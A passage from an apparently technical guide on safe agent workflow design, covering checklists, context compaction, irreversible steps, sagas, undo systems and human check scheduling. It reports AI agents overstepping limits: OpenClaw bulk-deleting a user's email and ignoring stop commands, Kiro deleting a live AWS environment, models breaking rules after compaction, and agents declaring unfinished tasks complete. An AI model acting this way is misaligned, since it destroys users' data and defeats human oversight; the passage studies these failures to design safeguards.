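This supports Degani and Wiener's view that interruptions are dangerous, but not their claim that reliability falls steadily down the list. The students made more sequence errors on the middle steps than on those at either end of the word. They also had to remember their place, whereas someone ticking items off a written list has a record of it. Errors in familiar routines are much rarer. Altmann and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants had to make 50 cups of coffee before the researchers had enough errors to analyse.

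After an interruption, the students repeated the last step more often than they skipped the next one, though the difference was clear only for longer interruptions. In the migration, a technician who returns from a phone call might therefore run the script again and duplicate the records. The script can guard against this by writing a completion marker to the database when it finishes and exiting at the start of any later run if the marker already exists.

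Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, examined a different error, the post-completion error, in which someone forgets a final step that comes after the main goal has been reached. Their example is leaving a bank card in the machine after taking the cash. People already know they need their card, so more training is unlikely to help much. Interruptions and a heavy load on working memory make the error more common. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* describes a computer model that reproduced a 30% effect of interruptions on post-completion errors in one laboratory task. The surest remedy is to redesign the procedure. For example, if customers swipe their card at a cash machine, the machine never takes it from them, so there is no final step to forget.

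In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) report on such errors in ordinary work. They observed 60 flights at three airlines in two countries and recorded every departure from procedure and whether the crew caught it. They counted between one and 38 deviations per flight, about 15 on average.

| Kind of deviation | Number | Share the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | 194 | more than 14% |
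| Monitoring | 391 | about 6% |
| Operating procedures | 314 | more than 35% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Crews may have noticed more than 18% of the deviations, because the observers couldn't tell whether a colleague had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. The total also includes 137 cases in which a pilot omitted or delayed a routine call 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude, which a busy pilot may sometimes have done deliberately. Still, these were ordinary flights with trained crews, and most of the deviations went uncorrected.

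Degani and Wiener's advice to put the critical item first does not help much if a crew begins the checklist at the busiest moment. On 31 occasions, a crew began a checklist at a bad time. One captain called for the taxi checklist just as the aircraft was approaching a runway intersection, when the first officer should have been looking outside. So a procedure also needs to specify when to begin the checklist.

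Repeating a check is also less effective than it seems. The three airlines required pilots to set the controls from memory and then verify them with the checklist, but in 48 cases the pilots skipped all or part of the first step. Berman and Dismukes explain that many people struggle to check something carefully twice within a short time. On one flight, the first officer forgot a pressurisation setting, and the crew then missed the error during two checklists that covered the panel. A second check is more useful if it requires a different action from the first.

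### How an agent loses an instruction

An AI agent can't be distracted by a radio call, because the language model normally receives the whole conversation so far before each action, and an hour's pause changes nothing in it. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation approaches that limit, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model no longer receives that rule.

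Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email, blamed compaction. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what it would archive or delete and not to act until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:01 p.m. Yue wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands.

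The screenshot makes the deletions and the failed stop commands credible, but all the evidence comes from Yue, so the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes the events as reported. The cause is less certain. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". Her question had just restated the rule, so although the reply seems to contradict her explanation, it is poor evidence of what was in the agent's context while it was deleting emails.

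Compaction alone doesn't explain why the agent continued after being told to stop, because those messages were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* cites commenters who say OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot was just that word. Whatever the reason, a person supervising an agent needs a stop control that works outside the conversation, and should test it before the run.

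In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's explanation by recreating the task with an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five ways of telling the agent to continue. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary dropped the approval rule in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, though it doesn't prove what happened to her inbox.

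Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued partly because a summary can change a request for suggestions into a task of deleting email, which conflicts with the reminder.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed rules in long conversations and research logs, and the compaction methods kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. In one set of agent conversations, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and fell as the conversations grew towards 100,000. This fits Yue's experience with the two inboxes, and it means a short trial may not reveal the problem.

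Where a rule is written also affects whether it survives compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to break those rules. No model broke a rule while it was in view, but after compaction the models broke the rules 30% of the time. In a further test on three of the models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and was not compacted. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory.

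A rule in a file survives compaction if the software reloads the file afterward, but a copy loaded only once at the start can disappear with the rest of the conversation. The result for memory entries and the advice given after Yue's incident can therefore both be true, though they seem to conflict. Her agent wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md, and Tom's Hardware says the contents of that file effectively survive compaction. The company has to find out whether its own software reloads the file after compaction.

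The danger is greatest for rules that a model has no other reason to follow. After compaction, Chen's models emailed outsiders at a rate 62 percentage points higher, but their rate of deleting a production database rose by only 14 points, probably because their training makes them cautious about such deletions. The ban on deleting the old tables in the migration may be closer to the email rule, since clearing out tables that look obsolete is ordinary maintenance. Chen used deliberately short summaries, so the 30% figure may be too high for less aggressive compaction. Restoring the rule after every compaction added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. But a similar reminder failed in 13 of Wang's 100 sessions, so designers should not rely on reminders to prevent every violation.

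A model may give some parts of a long text less weight even when nothing has been removed. *@skills* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used the beginning and end of a long context better than the middle, and followed the system message less as a conversation continued. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), however, found no consistent link between an instruction's position in a list of ten and whether models followed it. These results are compatible because the middle of a list of ten is much easier to find than one line in the middle of a day's log.

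The evidence for repeating an instruction is stronger than the evidence for putting it in any particular place. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested the same instructions in different places. Models complied 26% of the time when the instruction was in a tool's description, and 65% when it was repeated. Compliance depended much more on what the instruction required than on where it was, so moving a rule that the model tends to ignore will achieve little.

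Models also tend to follow the later of two conflicting instructions. In the realistic documents tested by *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), they did so more than half the time in 25 of 26 model settings. This is a reason to repeat a prohibition just before the dangerous step. But a stray line in a file the agent opens late, such as "remove legacy tables when finished", may also override a prohibition stated at the start.

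Agents can also forget final steps. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark in which models plan kitchen tasks, found that the plans often omit actions needed after the dish is ready, such as turning off the oven, and calls this "post-goal neglect". *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on office software, has an error category for agents that declare a task complete while work remains. The outcome resembles the bank card left in the machine, but the cause may be different. *SIMMER* attributes the neglect to planning that centres on the goal, and protecting an agent from interruptions can't fix a plan that never contained the final step.

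### Arranging the migration

The ban on deleting the old tables before the comparison should go in the system message, once the company has confirmed that its software exempts that message from compaction. Putting the ban only at the top of the change request is a poor choice, because by step 7 the request is the oldest text in the conversation and the most likely to have been summarised. The software should also insert the ban again at the start of steps 6 and 7. If step 6 begins in a new session, the ban should be included there too.

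These measures make an early deletion less likely, but they don't replace the limit on the credential's permissions. The company can test the written rule separately on a copy of the data by letting a session grow as long as the real one, triggering a compaction, telling the agent to continue, and checking whether it tries to delete the old tables.

The target database is the migration's equivalent of the flaps. It needs a check in step 1 and another in step 6, because the connection may have changed since step 1 or may never have matched the request. The two checks should involve different actions. In step 1, the agent asks the database's owner which database the request means. In step 6, the script reads the connected database's unique identifier, compares it with the one the owner confirmed, and stops if they differ.

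The second check should come before the application stops accepting orders. Once customers are waiting, everyone is under pressure to finish, as the Delta crew was after its clearance. The company can't compare record counts that early, because the new tables have to be full first. But it can write the queries in advance, agree on how long the pause may last, and choose a quiet hour to begin.

The backup's age is the other item worth rechecking. If the backup is older than the agreed limit when step 6 is due, the agent has to make a new one and test that it restores, because the test in step 3 covered only the old file. Many more repeated checks would risk the carelessness that Degani and Wiener feared in people, and would fill an agent's context sooner.

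Revoking the credential is a typical post-completion step. By then the new tables work, customers are ordering again, and nothing looks wrong if an administrator credential stays open. The revocation is even easier to forget if the company waits a week before step 7, because the session that ran the migration will have ended and the people involved will have moved on to other work. It then becomes a postponed task that someone has to remember, like the fuel at Denver.

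The company can avoid this by setting an expiry time when it issues the credential. If the script should take two hours, the credential might last eight (both figures are illustrative), because a credential that expired midway could leave the records split between the old and new tables. An administrator would issue a separate credential for step 7 a week later, and it would work only on the old tables and only for an hour. Both credentials would then expire even if nobody remembered to remove them.

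Expiry still leaves a few hours in which someone could misuse the first credential, so the agent should also revoke it as soon as step 6 is complete. Revoking it before customers return would put the removal ahead of the main goal, but would slow a repair if the new tables failed in the first few minutes. It is better to keep the change request open until a separate program has tried to log in with the credential and failed. The agent can report that the migration is finished before then, but the request stays on the list of unfinished work.

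## Put irreversible steps after the steps that can expose an error

A good record can't show that deleting the old copy in step 7 is safe, but the order of the steps can provide some of the missing protection. Every step between a mistake and the deletion is a chance to notice the mistake while someone can still repair it.

Suppose the agent makes an early error with probability e, and each of r later reversible steps exposes it with probability d. A single step misses the error with probability 1 − d. If the steps miss it independently, the error reaches the irreversible step with probability:

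P(error reaches the irreversible step) = e(1 − d)ʳ

Suppose the agent chooses the wrong database in 2% of runs (e) and each later step has a 30% chance of exposing the error (d). Both values are illustrative. If the agent deleted the old copy immediately after choosing the database, a wrong choice would reach the deletion in 1 run in 50. With five steps in between, as in the migration, that falls to 0.34%, or about 1 run in 300. Each added step helps less than the one before: the first catches 6 errors per 1,000 runs, and the fifth catches 1.4.

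Errors made in later steps are less likely to be noticed before the deletion in step 7. If each of steps 1 to 6 introduces an error in 2% of runs, about 59 unnoticed errors per 1,000 runs reach step 7. Of these, 20 come from step 6, because there is no step between it and the deletion to expose them, and only 3 come from step 1. The company therefore gains most by adding a step between 6 and 7 that can reveal a faulty script, such as a comparison of the records and a week of normal trading.

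The formula doesn't hold when the later steps share the wrong assumption. If steps 2 to 5 all take the target from the same wrong variable, the agent will successfully back up, restore and test the wrong database, so d is zero. If half of all target errors are of this kind, five steps reduce the risk only to 1.2%, and no number of similar steps can bring it below 1%. A step exposes an error only if the error visibly changes what happens. Counting the records in the backup can't reveal a wrong target by itself, but comparing the count with the number of customers the database's owner expects could.

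The value of d also depends on who does the checking. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, restored each task to the point just after the error, and had 12 models continue from there. Many such errors look like successes. For example, when an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system returned a success message. Without help, the models corrected 2% of the errors on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21%. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or which action was wrong, left the average at 2%, but specific repair guidance raised it to 11%.

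These rates include errors that nobody could have fixed, and correcting an error is harder than noticing it. In customer-service runs without repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error 74% of the time, but no other model did so more than 6% of the time. A designer who relies on the agent alone to notice its mistakes should assume that d is much lower than 30% at each step, unless tests on that agent show otherwise.

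### Which test to run first

Several tests may have to pass before an irreversible step, and their order affects how long the work takes. Suppose test A takes time a and fails with probability p, while test B takes time b and fails with probability q. The agent stops at the first failure. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)b on average, because B runs only if A passes. Running B first takes b + (1 − q)a. Comparing the two shows that A should go first when:

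a / p < b / q

With more than two tests, swapping any neighbouring pair that breaks this rule saves time, so the best order runs from the lowest to the highest ratio of running time to failure probability. A 1-minute test that fails 10% of the time has a ratio of 10, and a 10-minute test that fails 20% of the time has a ratio of 50. The two tests take 10 minutes on average with the 1-minute test first (1 + 0.9 × 10), and 10.8 minutes in the reverse order (10 + 0.8 × 1).

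Sometimes the longer test should run first. A 2-minute test that fails only 1% of the time scores 200, so it belongs after the 10-minute test, though this order saves little time (an average of 11.6 minutes instead of 11.9).

The rule assumes that the tests fail independently and can run in any order, but the restore test can't run before the backup. The rule only saves time, because every test has to pass whatever the order. A test of something that may change, such as whether an application still reads the old tables, has to run shortly before the deletion, whatever its score. If that test is quick, the agent can also run it early, so that it doesn't spend an hour on the other tests before finding a failure.

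### Sagas

A database transaction either completes every change in a group or cancels them all. This works badly for jobs that last hours, because a long transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into a series of short transactions and pairs each with a compensating action that reverses its effects.

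*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. The agent has to cancel the bookings, normally in reverse order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones. This compensation doesn't restore the original situation, because the airline may charge a fee and someone else may have taken the last seat on another flight in the meantime.

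Later work on sagas divided their steps into three kinds. A compensable step has an action that can reverse it. Once the pivot step succeeds, the saga can no longer go back and has to finish. A retriable step can be repeated safely until it succeeds. The compensable steps go before the pivot and the retriable ones after it, so the saga can undo its completed steps if a step fails before the pivot succeeds, and retry any step that fails afterward.

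| Step | Kind | How to reverse or finish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the target | Changes nothing | Correct the answer |
| 2. Back up | Compensable | Delete the new backup |
| 3. Test the restore | Compensable | Discard the restored data |
| 4. Write the script | Compensable | Discard the file |
| 5. Run on a copy | Compensable | Discard the copy |
| 6. Run on production | Compensable while the old copy exists | Switch the application back to the old tables and copy newer orders into them |
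| 7. Delete the old copy | Pivot | Nothing restores the orders that exist only there |
| 8. Revoke the credential | Retriable | Repeat until a login with it fails |

Step 6 is compensable only if the agent has a second script that converts new orders back to the old structure, because after the switch those orders exist only in the new tables. The agent should write that script in step 4 and test it in step 5. Without it, the company would have to choose between keeping a faulty migration and losing orders, which in practice makes step 6 the pivot.

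A retriable step can also come earlier, as long as no compensation depends on that step not having run. Revoking the first credential right after step 6 would break this condition, because the agent couldn't run the reverse script until an administrator issued a new credential.

It is easy to misjudge whether a step is retriable. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted agents at different moments in 12 simulated business workflows and measured how often they recovered, counting only workflows that the same agent completed when nothing went wrong. Two commercial models that simply retried recovered 78% of the time when the failure came before any change, and never duplicated anything. When the change had gone through but the confirmation was lost, they recovered only 21% of the time. They often failed because they made the change again.

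The remedy for a lost confirmation is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When every system in the test recognised these keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The keys helped far less when only some systems recognised them, with 33% recovery.

Retrying and keys both recovered 0% of the time in the four workflows that could fail halfway through a change. Inspecting the system before retrying worked for one of the four, but not for the database migration, where some of the new tables existed and the database's records did not match them. In step 6, the completion marker prevents a second complete run, but a script that halts midway never writes it. The script should therefore make its changes in a single transaction if the database allows it. Otherwise it should record its progress and clear out partial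 work before starting again, which is safe only while customers are still locked out.

### What undo can restore

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

- Someone has recorded its earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the undo can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

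A backup can meet the first condition but fail the other two. If the migration script emails every customer, restoring the database won't recall those emails.

Restoring a database exactly to its earlier state can delete changes other people have made since. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command dropped the table along with the row. Restoring the backup from step 2 after customers have returned would likewise delete every order placed since. A guard that checked for later changes and stopped the undo when it found them protected the row, but left the undo unfinished. The tests made the changes one at a time, so they don't show what happens if a customer places an order during the restoration.

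People may also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and then Sufi, with suggestions from an AI system, rated 148 of them again. Only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others changed to a less reversible rating. A single co-author's review can't show which ratings were right, but the disagreement is another reason to test an undo before relying on it.

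Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of their agents' runs state by state. In nine cases, they could establish exactly when an error became unfixable. Each time it was at the erroneous action itself, so a check after the action would have come too late to help. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run.

### Staging and undo for agents

Most research on agents has given little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do offer one: some reverse completed actions, and others hold actions back until the whole set passes a check.

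*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. A language model plans the work and writes the compensating actions. Perera and colleagues criticise this approach because the model may invent a wrong compensating action. Their own system, RAC, records each action in a log and uses ordinary code to work backwards through it. They report that RAC was at least 1.5 times better than recovery led by a language model on both time and the amount of text processed. But when RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects, which is dangerous. Deleting the old copy has no compensating action, so RAC would skip the one step in the migration that nobody can reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes the safer default of requiring explicit authorisation for any action without compensation.

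An undo also has to cover what the agent remembers. If the company restores the database but not the conversation, the agent may continue as though the script had run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by saving the agent's context and its working environment together, so that both return to the same moment. The agent also receives information from the failed attempt, which may keep it from repeating the mistake. The method works only for an environment the system controls.

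Holding actions back avoids some of these difficulties. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It then checks everything together and either releases the whole set or discards it. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work but would have deleted more files than the policy permitted. Cordon could cancel the deletions because they were only staged.

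An unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45 risky workflows. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kind of multi-step risk that Cordon is designed to catch, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other failures. Cordon cannot undo an action after release, and if a crash interrupts a command, a person has to work out how far it got.

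*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% described unrecoverable cases. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor problems, so this is not the rate for agents in general. The paper also introduces YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state.

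YoloFS was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The user could still reject the changes in all 3.

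This is far better than the 2% in *SecondChance*. The models and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that YoloFS showed the agent a list of changed files and let it undo changes with a single command. The 3 misses suggest a risk for the migration, because deleting the old tables after copying their contents is exactly what was requested. An agent that sees "old tables deleted" in a list of changes has no reason to object, even if the new tables are incomplete.

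YoloFS can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. Its staging also wouldn't cover a production database on another server. Cordon would presumably hold a command to such a database in its outbox, which delays the damage but doesn't show what the command would do. For the migration, the trial on a copy in step 5 has to show that.

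### The AWS outage

In December 2025 a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised on 20 February 2026. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder. PC Gamer quotes one source as saying the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

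Amazon disputes much of this in a post that blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. It also says the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool or with manual work, and that the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is entirely false. An AWS spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

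The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Amazon did not say in its post what Kiro did or how long the interruption lasted, and an overly broad role would explain how an agent was able to delete a live environment. Neither account shows whether a person with the same access would have chosen the same fix.

If the plan was reported accurately, its order was poor, whoever chose it. Deleting an environment before recreating it means that any fault in the new one appears only after the old one is gone. It is safer to build the new environment beside the old one, test it, move the users across, and delete the old one last. Running both costs more and may not have been practical in this case, but a failed build would not have interrupted any users.

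### Critical first, irreversible last

Degani and Wiener's advice to put the most critical checklist items first is compatible with leaving irreversible steps until late. Their advice concerns items that do harm if someone leaves them out, such as setting the flaps, whereas an irreversible step does harm if someone carries it out wrongly or too soon. In a workflow that deletes data, confirming the target, making the backup and testing the restore are critical in their sense, so they go early, when the agent and the people involved are least likely to be hurried. The deletion goes after every step that might reveal a reason not to do it.

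Facts verified during preparation can change before the commitment. If the company waits a week before step 7, an application that nobody uses on weekdays may have started reading the old tables, or a provider that keeps backups for seven days may have deleted the one from step 2. So the rule is to prepare and verify early, commit late, and, just before committing, recheck whatever could have changed.

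The recheck for step 7 confirms that the database is the right one, the old and new records match, a readable backup exists, and nothing still uses the old tables. The same script should run these checks and then the deletion, and stop if any check fails, because if the agent runs the checks at noon and someone approves the deletion at five, the results are five hours old.

The company can also add a step whose only purpose is to expose an error. Before deleting the old tables, the agent renames them and leaves them for the week. Any application that still reads them will fail at once, and restoring the names repairs it in seconds. In the exposure formula, this reversible step has a d close to 1 for the mistake of deleting tables that are still in use, as long as every application runs at least once during the week. Renaming would not reveal missing records, so the comparison is still necessary.

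### When waiting does harm

All of this assumes that delay is cheap. In an emergency it isn't, and one more check is worth the wait only if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm the delay causes:

(chance of an error) × d × (loss if the error goes through) > harm from waiting

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the planned deletion is wrong, a ten-minute check would expose the error 30% of the time, and a wrong deletion would cost $500,000. The check is then worth $3,000 on average. On a quiet evening the delay costs almost nothing, so the agent should wait. If the old tables have filled the disk and customers can't place orders, at a cost of $1,000 a minute, waiting costs $10,000, which is more than the check is worth. The answer is sensitive to these illustrative figures. If the wrong deletion would cost $5 million, the check is worth $30,000 and the agent should wait even during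 the outage.

People are unlikely to estimate such figures well during an outage, so the company should work them out in advance. It should also look for a reversible action that gives it more time to decide. Adding disk space would let customers order again without anyone having to delete data. If a script is corrupting records, pausing all writes stops the damage while someone investigates. If an administrator credential may have been stolen, the company should revoke it immediately, without waiting for confirmation, because issuing a new credential is easy and an intruder's actions may be permanent.

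Sometimes an emergency requires an irreversible action. The agent can then skip the slow checks and keep those that catch the most errors for the time they take, as in the test-ordering rule. Comparing the database's identifier takes a second, so skipping it almost never makes sense. A person should decide whether to drop the other checks. The PocketOS deletion happened during a routine task, so waiting for a person to answer would have done little harm.

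## Place human checks along the run

A person can check an agent's work after every step, only at the end, or at a few chosen points. Checking every step catches mistakes early but takes so much attention that the person might as well do the task. Checking only at the end is quick if nothing has gone wrong, but an early mistake can spoil all the work after it, and the agent may have done something that nobody can undo by the time the person checks. Checking at a few chosen points avoids both problems if the designer has a good way to choose them.

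Few workflows seem to include any human check. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows on n8n, a platform for automating tasks, and found that only 2.78% had a person between the language model's output and an external action. In 68%, the output led to an action directly or through programmed logic. Many of those actions may be harmless, so the figures don't show how often a necessary check is missing.

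### How people look for an agent's mistake

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) offer a method for choosing where in a run to place human checks. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks, such as filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants checked every step of the first task but only the results of the other four.

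Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Constant checking was no more popular, and one participant said that if every step needed a check, "I'd rather do it myself". ChatGPT Agent lets users take control at any moment, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look.

Most participants first checked whether the current state looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the record one step at a time until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from that step onward.

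### A schedule that minimises the user's time

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing into a scheduling problem. After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect. If the work is correct before step i, that step succeeds with probability pᵢ. Once a step goes wrong, the work stays incorrect until someone repairs the mistake.

The scheduling software can't detect which state the work is in. Its only information is that everything up to the last verified step was correct. After each step except the last, it either lets the agent continue or prompts the user to check the work. It always prompts a check after the last step.

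Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time for one check, d is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and r is the time to redo one step. P(i, j) is the chance that steps i + 1 to j all succeed. F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is in step m, and the sum covers every m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time remaining once the user has verified step j, assuming the best schedule from there.

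If the state at j is right, the user spends only c and the run continues from j. If the first mistake is in step m, the user inspects m − i steps and the agent redoes j − m + 1 of them. The schedule then resumes from step m − 1, the last step known to be right. In the full version, the three times can differ from step to step. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time needed to explain a correction, because every error requires that time wherever the checks are.

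The solver works backward from the end of the last step, where V is zero because no work remains. It finds the best next check from each earlier step in turn until it reaches the start. Each calculation uses values the solver has already found, except for V(i) itself, which appears on both sides of the equation because the work returns to position i if the first unchecked step fails.

### A worked example

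Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Suppose the user has verified step 4. Step 5 fails 15% of the time, and a failure costs one unit to inspect and one to redo before the work is back in the same position:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4))

Collecting the V(4) terms gives 0.85 × V(4) = 1.3, so V(4) is 1.53.

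From step 3, checking after both step 4 and step 5 takes 3.06 units on average, while checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so the check after step 4 adds more time than it saves. Working back to the start gives the following values.

| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
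| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The published text gives a different schedule, in which the best next check is at 2 from state 1, at 3 from state 2, and at 5 from state 3. The paper defines state 1 as the point after one step, and under that definition the formula gives 3, 5 and 5. The published schedule matches the table exactly if the state number instead means the next step to run, so that state 1 is the start of the task. A designer who took the text literally would check after steps 2, 3 and 5, which takes 8.02 units instead of 7.51.

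Reversing the order of the probabilities puts the two least reliable steps last. The first check then moves from after step 2 to after step 3, because the agent can complete more steps before a mistake becomes likely.

| Schedule | Least reliable steps first | Least reliable steps last |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| Check only at the end | 9.68 | 8.84 |
| Best schedule | 7.51 (after steps 2 and 5) | 7.52 (after steps 3 and 5) |

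When the only check is at the end, early mistakes set the work back the most, because it has to restart from the step that went wrong. After a mistake in step 4, for example, the first three steps can be kept. When the unreliable steps come last, a single final check is slightly faster than checking every step.

The first check doesn't have to be in exactly the right place. In the original order, moving it from after step 2 to after step 1 adds only 0.26 units, and moving it to after step 3 adds 0.48. A rough estimate of each step's reliability, from logs or expert judgement, may therefore be enough to place it.

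The number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a 16-step simulation, Zhou and colleagues' schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each step succeeded 99% of the time. When unreliable steps were clustered in the middle of a task, the schedule had more checks there. Checks that took longer were spaced further apart.

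### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. They used simulated agents so that speed and accuracy would be the same for everyone. The tasks were shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked, each with 8 to 16 steps. The researchers based the schedules on the assumption that 87.5%, 91% and 93% of steps would succeed in the three tasks, so roughly a third of runs would be flawless.

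Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same point. The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

Almost all the saving came from early errors. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it was late. The extra checks would only add time to a run without errors, so the 13.54% is a poor guide to results with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

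Nobody in the experiment checked every step, so the result shows only that chosen checks beat a single final one. Zhou and colleagues simulated other frequencies by giving each step a fixed chance of being followed by a check. Runs with very few or very many checks took longer than those in between. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. Every step within a task was equally reliable, so the exact positions couldn't make much difference. Positions matter more in a workflow like the migration, whose steps differ greatly.

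Some participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, and were then frustrated when the agent got them wrong. Designers should therefore place checks based on recorded errors, even when a task looks simple.

### Adding harm and missed errors

The schedule minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so it gives deleting a customer record the same weight as adding the wrong item to a shopping cart. Suppose each step of the migration succeeds 98% of the time and the timings match Zhou and colleagues' image-editing simulation, with 10 seconds for a check, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. The formula then puts the only check after step 8, when the agent has already deleted the old copy.

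It also assumes that the user can always tell a correct state from a wrong one. The first eight users missed an existing error in five of their 40 trials. The share of errors missed would be higher if some of those trials contained no error.

Zhou and colleagues leave harm to future research, and suggest that high-stakes actions may need compulsory checks whatever the agent's accuracy. A short calculation shows why. Let q be the chance that the state is already wrong when the agent reaches an irreversible step, u the chance that the checker misses this, and H the harm if the step goes ahead, in the same units as the time. A check just before the step is worthwhile when:

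q × (1 − u) × H > extra time the check takes

This is the same comparison as for a delay during an outage, except that the cost is now the checker's time.

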